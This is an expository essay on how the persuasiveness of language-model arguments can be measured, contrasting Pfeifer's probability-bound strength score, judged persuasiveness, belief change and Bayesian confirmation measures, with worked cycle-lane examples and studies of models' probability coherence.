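# Argument-strength scores as measures of how persuasive language models are

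## What it means for a language model's argument to be persuasive

Persuasion means changing what other people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Until recently only people did this, but a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can now write the case for or against a policy in seconds. Researchers have tested such texts on readers in politics, marketing, public health and charity appeals, usually to find out how persuasive they are. That question is hard to answer because "persuasive" has several meanings, and a text can be persuasive in one sense but not in another.

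*Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, repeats a widely adopted definition from communication research, in which persuasion is a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication while that person remains free to choose. By this definition, an argument that changes no one's mental state has not persuaded anyone, however good it is. Yet a good deal of research never checks whether such a change occurred. According to *I understand your perspective* (2026), much of the literature on language models concerns how persuasive people perceive the models' texts to be.

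To distinguish these meanings, suppose a town is considering a cycle lane, and a resident asks a language model for an argument about its effects. The model writes, "If the town builds the cycle lane, injuries will fall; the town will build it; so injuries will fall." The first two statements are the premises and the last is the conclusion. This pattern, which logicians call modus ponens, is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if both premises are true. The argument contains no statistics, anecdotes or expert opinions, so there is little in it besides the reasoning. Its conclusion is a prediction, so a reader can sensibly give it a probability, which is harder to do with a claim like "the town ought to build the lane".

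### Strength, judged persuasiveness and belief change

A resident who calls this argument persuasive might mean that its premises support its conclusion well. That support is the argument's *strength*, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading the argument. The argument is valid, but if the council has no money, the second premise is doubtful and the argument gives poor grounds for expecting fewer injuries. Strength therefore comes in degrees, and validity doesn't determine how strong an argument is. A *strength score* is any number that someone assigns to an argument to rate how well it supports its conclusion, without measuring whether a reader's belief changed. One such score, which the philosopher Niki Pfeifer calls *s*, is based on the range of probabilities that the premises allow for the conclusion.

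The resident might instead be reporting an impression that the argument sounds convincing. *Judged persuasiveness* is how persuasive a rater says an argument is, whether or not the rater's own belief changed. Researchers measure it by asking raters to score an argument on a scale or to choose the more convincing of two texts.

Or the resident might mean that the argument changes what people believe. *Belief change* is how much an argument changes the extent to which people accept a claim. Researchers measure it by comparing people's answers with their own earlier answers or with those of a control group that read nothing. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 24.4% of a control group agreed with a propaganda claim, compared with 43.5% of those who had read a model-written article for it.

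Bozdag and colleagues describe two company tests that measure persuasiveness differently. Anthropic asked people how far they agreed with a claim, showed them an argument by one of its Claude models, and asked again. OpenAI used posts from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Annotators scored the human replies and replies by OpenAI's models, and OpenAI calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would be rated higher than the human one. Because Anthropic measured belief change and OpenAI measured how persuasive annotators judged the replies to be, the two figures can't be compared directly to see which company's models persuade better.

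### How the meanings come apart

An argument's effect on beliefs can differ from its strength and from how persuasive people say it is. A sound proof is as strong as an argument can be, but it changes no beliefs if it is so long that nobody finishes it. Everyone at a party rally may call a speech persuasive even though they already agreed with it. A story about one child knocked off a bicycle may convince parents that a bike lane would reduce injuries, although a single accident is almost no evidence about what a lane would do. A leaflet may strike its readers as crude and still leave them thinking, a week later, that its claim is probably true.

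*People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments by the psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann, who wrote muddled arguments in which some of the evidence supported the claim and some opposed it. For each topic, they arranged essentially the same sentences in two orders, one ending in a left-leaning conclusion and the other in a right-leaning one. The same evidence cannot strongly support two opposed conclusions, but both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version whose conclusion matched their politics.

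In a follow-up, *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation*, Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this effect. They asked 112 Americans how true they thought eight political claims were, on a seven-point scale, and then had them rate an argument for each claim from 1 to 6. Half the arguments were good and half were inconsistent. Participants were told to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, not whether they agreed with it. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher on average. Each step up the belief scale added 0.20 points, which makes a difference of 1.2 points between the firmest disbeliever and the firmest believer. The comparison depends partly on how bad the inconsistent arguments were, since a worse set might have widened the 0.68-point gap. Even so, participants'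 ratings of strength also reflected a good deal of their prior opinion. They did notice quality, and there was no sign that the size of the gap between good and inconsistent arguments depended on what they already believed.

*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern outside the United States, among 840 British adults who rated identical arguments about immigration. Psychologists call it myside bias. *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, a paper on how people react to fallacies, cites half a dozen earlier studies of everyday arguments that also found it.

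Researchers disagree about whether judged persuasiveness even tracks belief change. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis that pools 40 results, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people said a message was and their attitude (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) explain critics' objection that such correlations compare people, whereas choosing between two messages requires comparing messages. The objection is a good one because some people respond well to advertisements in general. They will give high ratings and also shift their views more, which alone produces a positive correlation, even if the higher-rated of two messages changes readers' views less.

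Carrella and colleagues favour ratings. They cite a randomised study that followed participants over time, in which anti-vaping adverts rated as more persuasive led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This supports the use of ratings, though health adverts differ considerably from political arguments written by a language model. Noels and colleagues are more cautious and treat ratings as proxies, because a reader can find a message very persuasive in principle and keep the same opinion. They also describe experiments in which ChatGPT tailored messages to readers' personalities. The messages had smaller and less consistent effects on what people would pay or donate than on ratings.

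### Belief in numbers

Researchers express belief as a probability, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), both to measure how much an argument changes a belief and to say how much it should. A person's *prior belief* is the probability they give a claim before they encounter the argument, and their *posterior belief* is the probability they give it afterward. Suppose Ana, who lives in the town, gives 0.5 to the claim that injuries will fall, and 0.6 after reading the model's argument. Her belief has changed by 0.1, or ten percentage points. If nothing else affected her belief in the meantime, the argument caused the change. Something else usually could have, so researchers use control groups.

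A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing, supposing that another is true. Ana might think there is a 0.8 probability of fewer injuries if the town builds the lane, and still have no idea whether the town will build it.

The probability of a test result given a hypothesis can differ from the probability of the hypothesis given the result. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) discusses the argument that a drug is toxic because a test showed a toxic effect. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 drugs are toxic, and the test shows a toxic effect for 18 of those 20 and, wrongly, for 8 of the 80 harmless ones. If a drug is toxic, the probability that the test shows a toxic effect is 18 out of 20, or 0.9. If the test shows a toxic effect, the probability that the drug is toxic is 18 out of 26, or about 0.69. Someone who starts with a prior belief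 of 0.2 that the drug is toxic, and learns only that the test showed a toxic effect, should therefore end with a posterior belief of about 0.69. Bayes' theorem is the general rule for this calculation.

*Odds* express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. Equal changes in probability can be very different changes in odds. If one reader goes from 0.50 to 0.59 and another from 0.90 to 0.99, both have moved nine percentage points, but the first reader's odds rose from 1 to about 1.4, while the second's rose from 9 to 99.

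In Hahn and Oaksford's account, an argument's strength depends partly on prior belief, which explains why prior belief often affects people's judgements of strength. They compare "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" with the argument that a drug is not toxic because proper tests have shown no toxic effects. Both argue from an absence of evidence. The ghost argument is much weaker, partly because nobody has a test that would reliably detect a ghost and partly because most people already think ghosts very improbable. If this account is right, raters whose prior beliefs influence their judgements of strength are not necessarily making a mistake, as Deans-Browne and colleagues concede about their own participants.

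### Why score arguments without readers

If persuasiveness means changing beliefs, the direct way to measure it is to show people arguments and see whether their beliefs change, but this is expensive when there are many arguments. Carrella and colleagues paid each participant £1.20 to rate 15 adverts in about eight minutes, which is 8 pence per rating. If a developer wanted to compare five models on 20 topics, with 40 drafts from each model on each topic, there would be 4,000 texts to test. At the same rate, even collecting 50 ratings of each text, without measuring belief change, would cost £16,000 in fees and require more than 13,000 participants.

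Measuring belief change takes far more readers, because the differences between messages are small. Noels and colleagues cite a large study in which a single model-written message shifted attitudes to policies by about six percentage points. Distinguishing that message from one that shifts attitudes by five points would take nearly 10,000 readers per message, assuming that answers on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking readers for their views beforehand reduces the number, but it remains large, and the result goes out of date when the next model is released.

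Bozdag and colleagues want automatic measures partly because companies release new models too often for anyone to keep recruiting participants. They also raise an ethical concern that testing harmful persuasion on people can leave them believing something harmful. Speed can also matter within a single conversation. In an experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, a scoring model selected the most persuasive messages for each person, which a panel of readers could not have done in time.

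The cheapest substitute for a human rater is another language model, but evaluators cannot assume that its judgements match people's. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared models' judgements with the reports of forum users who had said whether a reply changed their view. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was between 0.079 and 0.178, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score a model gives an argument may partly reflect what persuades models, a circularity that Bozdag and colleagues also warn about.

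Anyone given a strength score for the cycle-lane argument should therefore ask whether it measures the support the premises give, the impression the argument makes on a rater, or something else, and what the score has been checked against. Researchers call such a check *validation* when the criterion comes from a separate source, such as measured belief change. Noels and colleagues excluded from their survey every study that measured persuasion only by properties of the text, with no response from a reader, so the survey provides no evidence that such scores predict what readers will do. It also matters what information about the reader the score requires. Ana began at 0.5, but a neighbour who began at 0.95 can rise by at most five percentage points, and a score that is the same for both of them does not reflect that difference.

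## Scoring an argument by the probability bounds on its conclusion

Someone who thinks the town will probably build the cycle lane, and that a lane would probably reduce injuries, has some reason to expect fewer injuries. These two premises set only a minimum and a maximum for the probability of fewer injuries, because injuries might also fall if the town never builds the lane. Pfeifer's score *s* is calculated from those two numbers.

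### Coherence

In *On argument strength*, Pfeifer treats probabilities as degrees of belief, so two people may give the same premise different probabilities without either being mistaken. But Pfeifer does require *coherence*, which means that a person's probabilities never commit them to a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Suppose Ana gives 0.7 to the claim that injuries will fall and 0.4 to the claim that they won't. To her, 70p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if injuries fall, and 40p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if they don't. If she buys both, she spends £1.10 and gets back exactly £1 whether or not injuries fall. If her two numbers added up to less than 1, someone could make a certain profit by buying both tickets from her.

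*Revealed Rationality* (2026) restates the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a person's probabilities avoid a guaranteed loss if and only if a single probability distribution fits all of them. Someone's beliefs about some claims can therefore limit what probability they can give another claim. Sometimes they determine it exactly. If Ana gives 0.7 to injuries falling, she has to give 0.3 to injuries not falling. Often, though, her other beliefs only narrow the probability to a range.

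### Deriving the bounds

Write T for "the town builds the lane" and H for "injuries fall". A reader grants each premise a probability:

- x = P(H given T), the probability that injuries fall if the town builds the lane
- y = P(T), the probability that the town builds it

Injuries can fall with the lane or without it. The law of total probability adds up these two routes, weighting each by how likely it is:

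P(H) = P(H given T) × P(T) + P(H given not-T) × P(not-T)

If u stands for P(H given not-T), the probability that injuries fall without a lane, this becomes

P(H) = xy + u(1 − y)

The premises don't constrain u, so coherence only requires u to lie between 0 and 1. P(H) is xy when u is 0 and xy + 1 − y when u is 1. Each value in between corresponds to some possible u, so these are the tightest bounds that the premises allow.

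With Pfeifer's numbers, x = 0.8 and y = 0.9, the town builds the lane in 90 of 100 equally likely futures, and injuries fall in 72 of those 90. The premises don't specify what happens in the other 10, so injuries might fall in none of them or in all of them. The probability that injuries fall is therefore at least 0.72 and at most 0.82.

Pfeifer calls the lower bound z′ and the upper bound z″, and defines the score as

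s = (1 − (z″ − z′)) × (z′ + z″)/2

The first factor is the *precision* of the interval, which is 1 minus the distance between the bounds. The second is its *location*, the midpoint of the bounds. In the example, the precision is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 and the location is 0.77, so s is about 0.69. Since Pfeifer multiplies the two factors, an argument scores well only if its conclusion is probable and the bounds are close together, and it scores the maximum of 1 only if its conclusion is certain.

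Pfeifer prefers this procedure to a confirmation measure because the procedure handles premises that contain an "if". A confirmation measure is a formula for how much the premises raise the probability of the conclusion.

### One text, several scores

The calculation used only the logical form of the argument's text. A reader supplied the values of x and y, and other readers will assign different ones. Pfeifer accepts this, since coherence allows people to disagree about premises. The following table shows the scores of the same three sentences about the cycle lane for five readers.

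| Reader's view of the premises | x | y | Bounds on the conclusion | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of both | 1 | 1 | exactly 1 | 1 |
| Fairly confident of both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Doubts that lanes reduce injuries | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Doubts that the town will build it | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0.325 |
| Thinks the town almost certainly won't | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.053 |

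Doubt that lanes reduce injuries lowers the interval without widening it, while doubt that the council will act widens it, because the argument then covers fewer possible futures. For this form of argument, the width of the interval is always 1 − y, so the precision is y.

A text therefore has no value of s by itself. A developer comparing two models' arguments for the lane has to specify whose premise probabilities to use, and the ranking can depend on that choice. Suppose one model argues from the lane and another writes, "If the council lowers the speed limit, injuries will fall; it will lower the limit; so injuries will fall." A reader who trusts the council to build the lane but not to enforce speed limits will score the first argument higher, and a reader with the opposite opinion will score the second higher.

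### Where the score behaves oddly

Suppose the model had left out the "if" sentence and written only, "The town will build the lane, so injuries will fall." A reader may be 90% sure that the town will build the lane, but no premise connects this to injuries, so the conclusion's probability can still be anything from 0 to 1. The precision is 0, so s is 0, which seems right for an argument that leaves its conclusion open.

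It seems less right when compared with the score of an argument that puts the probability of the conclusion at exactly 10%. That interval has no width, so s equals its location, 0.10. Most people would call this an argument against the conclusion, yet it scores higher than an irrelevant argument. Pfeifer can reply that both scores are low, but a measure of support for a conclusion should not rate an argument against it above an irrelevant one.

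Precision causes a similar problem higher up the scale. An argument that puts the conclusion's probability at exactly 0.5 scores 0.5. If the lower bound stays at 0.5 and the upper bound rises to 1, the conclusion is *at least* 50% probable, but s falls to 0.375. (Pfeifer gives 0.375 to 0.5 as the range of scores for conclusions with a probability of at least 0.5. That holds when the lower bound is 0.5, but a lower bound above 0.5 can produce a higher score, as in the 0.72 example above.) Raising the lower bound always raises s, but raising the upper bound raises s only until that bound reaches 0.5, and lowers it after that.

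As a result, s can be higher for the argument that makes its conclusion less probable. A conclusion with a probability of exactly 0.4 scores 0.40, while one with a probability somewhere between 0.5 and 1 scores 0.375, even though every probability in that interval is higher than 0.4. Someone who wants to know which text will leave readers more inclined to expect fewer injuries would surely pick the second argument. One can still defend the penalty for width, since a wide interval means the argument has left a lot unsettled, which a cautious reader may hold against it.

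The formula does not include the reader's prior belief in the conclusion. Suppose three readers all assign the premises probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9, so that coherence requires their belief in the conclusion to lie between 0.72 and 0.82. A reader who began at 0.5 must rise to at least 0.72, one who began at 0.95 must come down to 0.82 or less, and one who began at 0.75 need not move. The argument scores 0.69 for all three. A high s is therefore compatible with belief change in either direction or none, even in readers who reason perfectly.

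Real readers also favour arguments whose conclusions they already believe, as the ratings of political arguments showed. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues call this belief bias in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* Two readers who agree about x and y may still differ in this bias, and s has no term for it.

### The Ellsberg experiment

Pfeifer proposed that people judge an argument to be strong when its premises make the conclusion probable and determine that probability precisely, but left testing this to later research. *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* (Pfeifer and Pankka, 2017) tested the proposal with the Ellsberg paradox, a famous puzzle about betting.

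An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Bet 1 pays $100 if a ball drawn from the urn is red, and bet 2 pays $100 if it is black. Most people choose bet 1. Bet 3 pays if the ball is red or yellow, and bet 4 pays if it is black or yellow. Between these two, most people choose bet 4. The economist Daniel Ellsberg predicted both choices in 1961. Together they are paradoxical because bets 3 and 4 are bets 1 and 2 with a win on yellow added, and under the independence axiom of rational choice, adding the same prize to both options should not reverse a preference.

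Pfeifer and Pankka turned each bet into an argument. The premises are always that the probability of red is 0.33 and that of black-or-yellow is 0.67, and the conclusion gives the probability of winning. For bet 2, the premises allow any probability of black between 0 and 0.67, so the precision is 0.33, the location is about 0.33 and s is 0.11. The table shows all four arguments and the average strength participants gave each, on a scale from 0 ("extremely weak") to 10 ("extremely strong").

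| Argument for | Wins on | Bounds | s | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | red | exactly 0.33 | 0.33 | 5.20 |
| Bet 2 | black | 0 to 0.67 | 0.11 | 3.98 |
| Bet 3 | red or yellow | 0.33 to 1 | 0.22 | 5.77 |
| Bet 4 | black or yellow | exactly 0.67 | 0.67 | 6.95 |

The score ranks bet 1 above bet 2 and bet 4 above bet 3, as people do. These rankings come from differences in precision, because the midpoints within each pair are practically equal. A score based on location alone would predict no preference in either pair.

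The participants were 60 Finnish-speaking university students, none of them majoring in psychology, mathematics, statistics or philosophy. They first chose the stronger argument in each pair, then rated all four arguments, and finally chose between the bets themselves. Half the students judged which argument was stronger for *knowing* which bet to choose (the epistemic wording), and half judged which was more *convincing* (the persuasive wording). Each student saw the probabilities of the premises, the conclusion, or both. Pfeifer and Pankka assigned ten students to each of the six combinations of wording and probabilities shown.

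In the direct comparisons, 73.3% of the students ranked the argument for bet 1 above the one for bet 2, and 75.0% ranked the argument for bet 4 above the one for bet 3. When they ranked the bets themselves, the figures were 93.3% and 76.7%. Only 56.7% ranked both pairs of arguments in the order that s predicts, but this was by far the most common pattern.

Neither the wording nor the display made a significant difference. With 30 students on each side, the comparison is too small to establish that people use "strong" and "convincing" interchangeably, so it doesn't justify using a strength score as a stand-in for judged persuasiveness. It also concerns arguments in which there is little to find convincing except the numbers.

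Pfeifer and Pankka then used each student's ratings to predict the same student's choice of bets. For bets 1 and 2, 55.0% chose as predicted, 18.3% did not, and 26.7% had rated the two arguments equally, which allowed no prediction. For bets 3 and 4, the figures were 56.7%, 23.3% and 20.0%. Leaving out the ties, the predictions were right 75.0% and 70.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions of how students ranked the arguments did slightly better, at 77.3% and 75.0%. These results show that students who rate one argument above another tend to bet accordingly. *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength* presents them as strong support for s, but the predictions did not use the formula.

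One result in the ratings also counts against the score. The argument for bet 1 has a higher s than the argument for bet 3 (0.33 against 0.22), but the students' mean rating was higher for bet 3. A simpler rule, three-quarters of the lower bound plus one-quarter of the upper, fits all four means better. It gives the arguments scores of 0.33, 0.17, 0.50 and 0.67, which rank them in the same order as the mean ratings. This rule has no separate term for precision. The interviews after the task also support it, since nearly all the students mentioned how high the probability was and only a few mentioned how wide the interval was. Some said they had looked only at the lower bound.

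Prakken, in *Probabilistic Strength of Arguments with Structure*, starts by measuring strength as the probability that the premises and the conclusion are all true. This measure also lacks a term for precision. If the "if" sentence about the lane counts as a general rule and not as a premise, the measure equals xy, the probability that the town builds the lane and injuries fall. This is the lower bound in Pfeifer's interval. In the Ellsberg task, the lower bounds alone would have predicted both of the popular choices.

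Pfeifer and Pankka mention other kinds of average and suggest weighting location or precision more heavily where the context calls for it. A weighted version might well fit the ratings, but four arguments about one urn aren't enough data to choose the weights. The experiment validates only the order that s gives within two pairs of short arguments whose probabilities were printed on the page or followed directly from the contents of the urn. Participants didn't change their minds about anything or have to find the premises in ordinary prose.

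### From a model's prose to premises

Language models seldom write in numbered premises. Here is an invented but typical paragraph arguing for the lane: "Most of our cycling injuries happen where bikes and lorries share the road. A separate lane takes them off it, and the council has already set the money aside. Don't our children deserve safer streets?" To calculate s for this paragraph, someone first has to extract the premises, decide how they fit together, and find a probability for each.

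The paragraph states neither its conclusion nor the premise that injuries will fall if the town builds the lane. Without that premise, s is 0, as shown above. Any sensible analyst will supply it, but then the score depends partly on something the analyst wrote. The question about children makes the paragraph more appealing, but it has no probability, so it doesn't affect the score.

Programs can do some of the extraction. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026) describes a system in which language models pick out the separate arguments in a written debate. In the example reported in detail, which is 327 words long, the system found 9.9 distinct arguments on average. Computing s would also require extracting the premises inside each argument.

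An argument's logical form affects its score even when everyone agrees on the premises. The sentence about the council's money is a reason to expect the lane. An analyst could account for it informally by giving the lane a probability of 0.9, which leaves s at 0.69. Or the analyst could write it into the argument, with a probability of 0.9 that the money is there and 0.95 that the town builds the lane if it is. The probability of the lane then lies between 0.855 and 0.955, the probability of fewer injuries lies between about 0.68 and 0.83, and s falls to 0.65. Spelling out the reason lowers the score because each extra step leaves more room for things to happen some other way.

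The word "if" can also be read in more than one way. Pfeifer reads it as a conditional probability, but elementary logic uses the material conditional, which is false only when the town builds the lane and injuries don't fall. On that reading, premises with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9 give the conclusion a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and s is about 0.68. The difference between the readings is small here but becomes large when the lane is unlikely, because the material conditional is true whenever the town doesn't build. A reader who is 95% sure that the council has no money for the lane would have to give "if the town builds the lane, injuries will fall" a probability of at least 0.95, whatever they think of cycle lanes.

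The hardest part is getting the probabilities. Persuasive writing works largely by making premises believable, with figures, examples or a confident tone, but s takes the believability of the premises as given. Two drafts with the same logical structure, one with plenty of good evidence and the other with none, get the same score if the analyst uses the same x and y for both. To capture the difference, the analyst would need the probabilities that readers give the premises after reading each draft. That would require recruiting readers, which strength scores are meant to avoid.

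### Asking a language model for the probabilities

Having another language model supply x and y would save effort, but the wording of the prompt matters. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (2025) reproduces a prompt that requests a single percentage for an argument, based on both how well it supports or refutes a statement and how true it is. For the cycle-lane argument, that would mix x with y. The product of x and y is 0.40 both for a reader with x = 0.8 and y = 0.5 and for a reader with x = 0.5 and y = 0.8, but s is 0.325 for the first and 0.40 for the second. In the debate system described above, prompting a model directly for the strength of arguments gave values of about 0.83, plus or minus 0.05, which were too close together to distinguish the arguments.

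Even with well-separated questions, a model's answers may not be coherent. A developer would normally put each question in a fresh prompt, so that one answer doesn't influence the next. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the answers still shouldn't contradict each other, because they estimate quantities that belong to the same probability distribution.

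Models from 2024 often gave inconsistent probabilities. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked seven of them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, for the probability of a claim and of its negation. The two should add up to 100%, but averaged across the models, the sum was off by more than ten percentage points in 72% of pairs.

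*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) looked for Dutch books in the forecasts of three models, asking the same questions in separate chats and in a single chat. Across separate chats, the models broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke them in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 in one. The models evidently could apply the rules when they could see their earlier answers. This suggests asking for all the premise probabilities together, though the model may then adjust its later answers to agree with a poor first one.

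*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) is the most relevant test for s because it tests the law of total probability, from which the bounds come. Potash gave short records, such as a news source's past accuracy, to seven models from 2026. Separate calls asked for the probability of a claim, the probability of an unstated fact, such as whether the source is careful, and the probability of the claim given each possible version of that fact. The later answers together imply a value for the first. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct answer differed from the implied one by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that remained when Potash reworded the questions, typically about 7 to 9 points for a claim near 50%. Averaging repeated answers would not remove these inconsistencies.

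All seven models were almost perfectly consistent on simple items that stated every probability as a number. In most models, words like "usually" reduced consistency only a little by themselves. The models were least consistent when the evidence was verbal and the claim combined several linked statements. On these items, the average gap was as large as the gap between 50% and 65% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and between 50% and 69% for Claude Haiku 5.5. Persuasive paragraphs resemble these items much more than the numerical ones. Potash tested a limited sample with one way of phrasing the conditional questions, so the exact figures may not carry over.

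In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal activity instead of their answers. They used classifiers trained to recognise when a model treats a statement as true, and applied them to 12 openly available models, most of them released in 2024. At most 0.21% of the pairs of statements they examined were exactly coherent, but the typical correction needed was small, between 1.5 and 6.2 percentage points depending on the subject matter. These estimates depend on the classifiers as well as on the models.

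Incoherence would be easy to overlook in the cycle-lane argument. Any x between 0 and 1 is compatible with any y, so the two answers cannot contradict each other and the formula will always return a score. The analyst can find a contradiction only by also asking the model how probable the conclusion is and checking whether the answer falls outside the bounds. This takes one more prompt and seems worth doing, since Potash found that less consistent answers also tended to be further from the truth.

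Errors of a few points matter because s magnifies them slightly. If the right values are 0.8 and 0.9 but the model is five points too high on both, the score is 0.79 instead of 0.69. If it is five points too low on both, the score is 0.61. With errors this large, a developer could not safely rank two drafts that scored 0.66 and 0.72. Even a perfectly coherent model's probabilities for claims about the council's finances may be very different from those of the people who will read the leaflet.

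As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied s to persuasive text written by a language model. Two recent projects come fairly close. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026) assigns strengths to the parts of ChangeMyView discussions and uses them to detect whether someone was persuaded, but it does not calculate them from probability bounds. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) compares the logical and subjective persuasiveness of 13 people and nine language-model set-ups in 192 debates on British politics. All nine set-ups ranked at the top for subjective persuasiveness but substantially lower for logical persuasiveness. Both rankings come from comparisons between debaters and don't assign probabilities to premises, so we can't tell from them how the same debates would score on s. They give some reason to expect a logic-based score to place models'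 arguments lower than their audiences do.

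## Scoring an argument by how far it should raise belief

"Injuries will fall, so injuries will fall" is a useless argument, but it can get a high score on *s*. If a reader is already 90% sure of the premise, both bounds on the conclusion are 0.9, and so is the score. Hahn and Oaksford discuss the same problem in "God exists, because God exists", which is valid but gives nobody a new reason to believe in God. They distinguish how convinced someone is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changes their conviction, which they call its force. An argument that only restates its premise has no force because it doesn't change anyone's conviction.

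On their account, an argument consists of a claim and evidence for it. The evidence has force if, by Bayes' theorem, learning it should raise belief in the claim. Evidence can have force even if the claim remains improbable, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a positive test for a very rare disease. Suppose one person in 1,000 has the disease, and the test comes back positive for 99% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. A positive result raises the probability of disease from 0.1% to about 9%. The patient probably doesn't have the disease, but the result is strong evidence for it.

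### Measuring the rise

Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The best-known confirmation measures of how far E raises belief in H are:

- the *difference*, P(H given E) − P(H)
- the *ratio*, P(H given E) ÷ P(H)
- the *likelihood ratio*, P(E given H) ÷ P(E given not-H)

The difference and the ratio compare the posterior belief with the prior. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. If the evidence should leave belief unchanged, the difference is 0 and both ratios are 1.

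Bayes' theorem connects the likelihood ratio to belief. It gives P(H given E) as P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E), and P(not-H given E) as P(E given not-H) × P(not-H) ÷ P(E). Dividing the first by the second cancels P(E) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If an argument should raise someone's belief in a claim from 0.1 to 0.3, their odds should go from 1/9 to 3/7, so the likelihood ratio is 27/7, or about 3.9. The table compares this argument with two others, each about a different claim.

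| Belief before and after | Difference | Ratio | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 11.0 |

Each measure ranks a different argument first. Of the first two arguments, the one that starts at 0.1 scores higher on the ratio, while the one that starts at 0.6 scores higher on the difference and the likelihood ratio. How far an argument should raise belief therefore depends on the measure chosen. The philosopher Branden Fitelson makes a similar complaint in *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation and the Problem of Measure Sensitivity*, where he says that a great many arguments in his own field, Bayesian confirmation theory, depend on an unacknowledged choice of measure.

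Choosing between the measures is hard because each follows from a reasonable-sounding principle, and these principles conflict. The difference follows from a rule about widening a claim. If "injuries will fall" is widened to "injuries will fall or stay the same", support for the claim should grow exactly when the evidence makes "stay the same" more probable. The ratio follows from the law of likelihood, under which evidence supports one claim more than another if that evidence is more probable when the first claim is true than when the second is.

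The likelihood ratio follows from *modularity*. This is the requirement that, when two reports are independent given whether the claim is true, the second counts for the same amount whether or not the reader has already seen the first. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 3, a reader who starts at 0.5 should go to 0.75 and then to 0.9. Using the difference in belief gives a score of 0.25 for the first report and 0.15 for the second, although they are equally good evidence, while the likelihood ratio is 3 for both. The likelihood ratio is therefore convenient for scoring a model's text that cites several studies, provided the studies are independent. Two studies that analyze the same accident records don't meet this condition.

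Few philosophers still defend the ratio. One problem is that its maximum depends on where the reader starts. A reader who starts at 0.6 can't go higher than 1, so even a conclusive proof has a ratio of only 1.67, while the table's first argument has a ratio of 3. Philosophers still disagree about the other measures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists defenders of the difference, the likelihood ratio, and a relative measure that divides the rise by the distance left to certainty. Others think that different measures capture different kinds of support. Vassend (2014), in *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, argues that only the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a good candidate for an interval scale, where equal steps stand for equal amounts, as in degrees Celsius. Reporting how much stronger one text is than another requires such a scale.

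### An audience whose beliefs nobody knows

Calculating a difference or a ratio requires knowing what the reader believed beforehand, but calculating a likelihood ratio doesn't. In the earlier drug example, the test showed a toxic effect for 90% of toxic drugs and 10% of harmless ones, so a toxic result has a likelihood ratio of 9. A laboratory can state that figure without asking anyone how toxic they expected the drug to be. A developer who publishes a model's texts for strangers would like such a figure for each text.

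Hahn and Oaksford also conclude that two people with different prior beliefs may still hold very different beliefs after hearing the same arguments, yet agree on which argument was stronger. If both are rational and disagree about which argument was stronger, they must disagree about a likelihood ratio.

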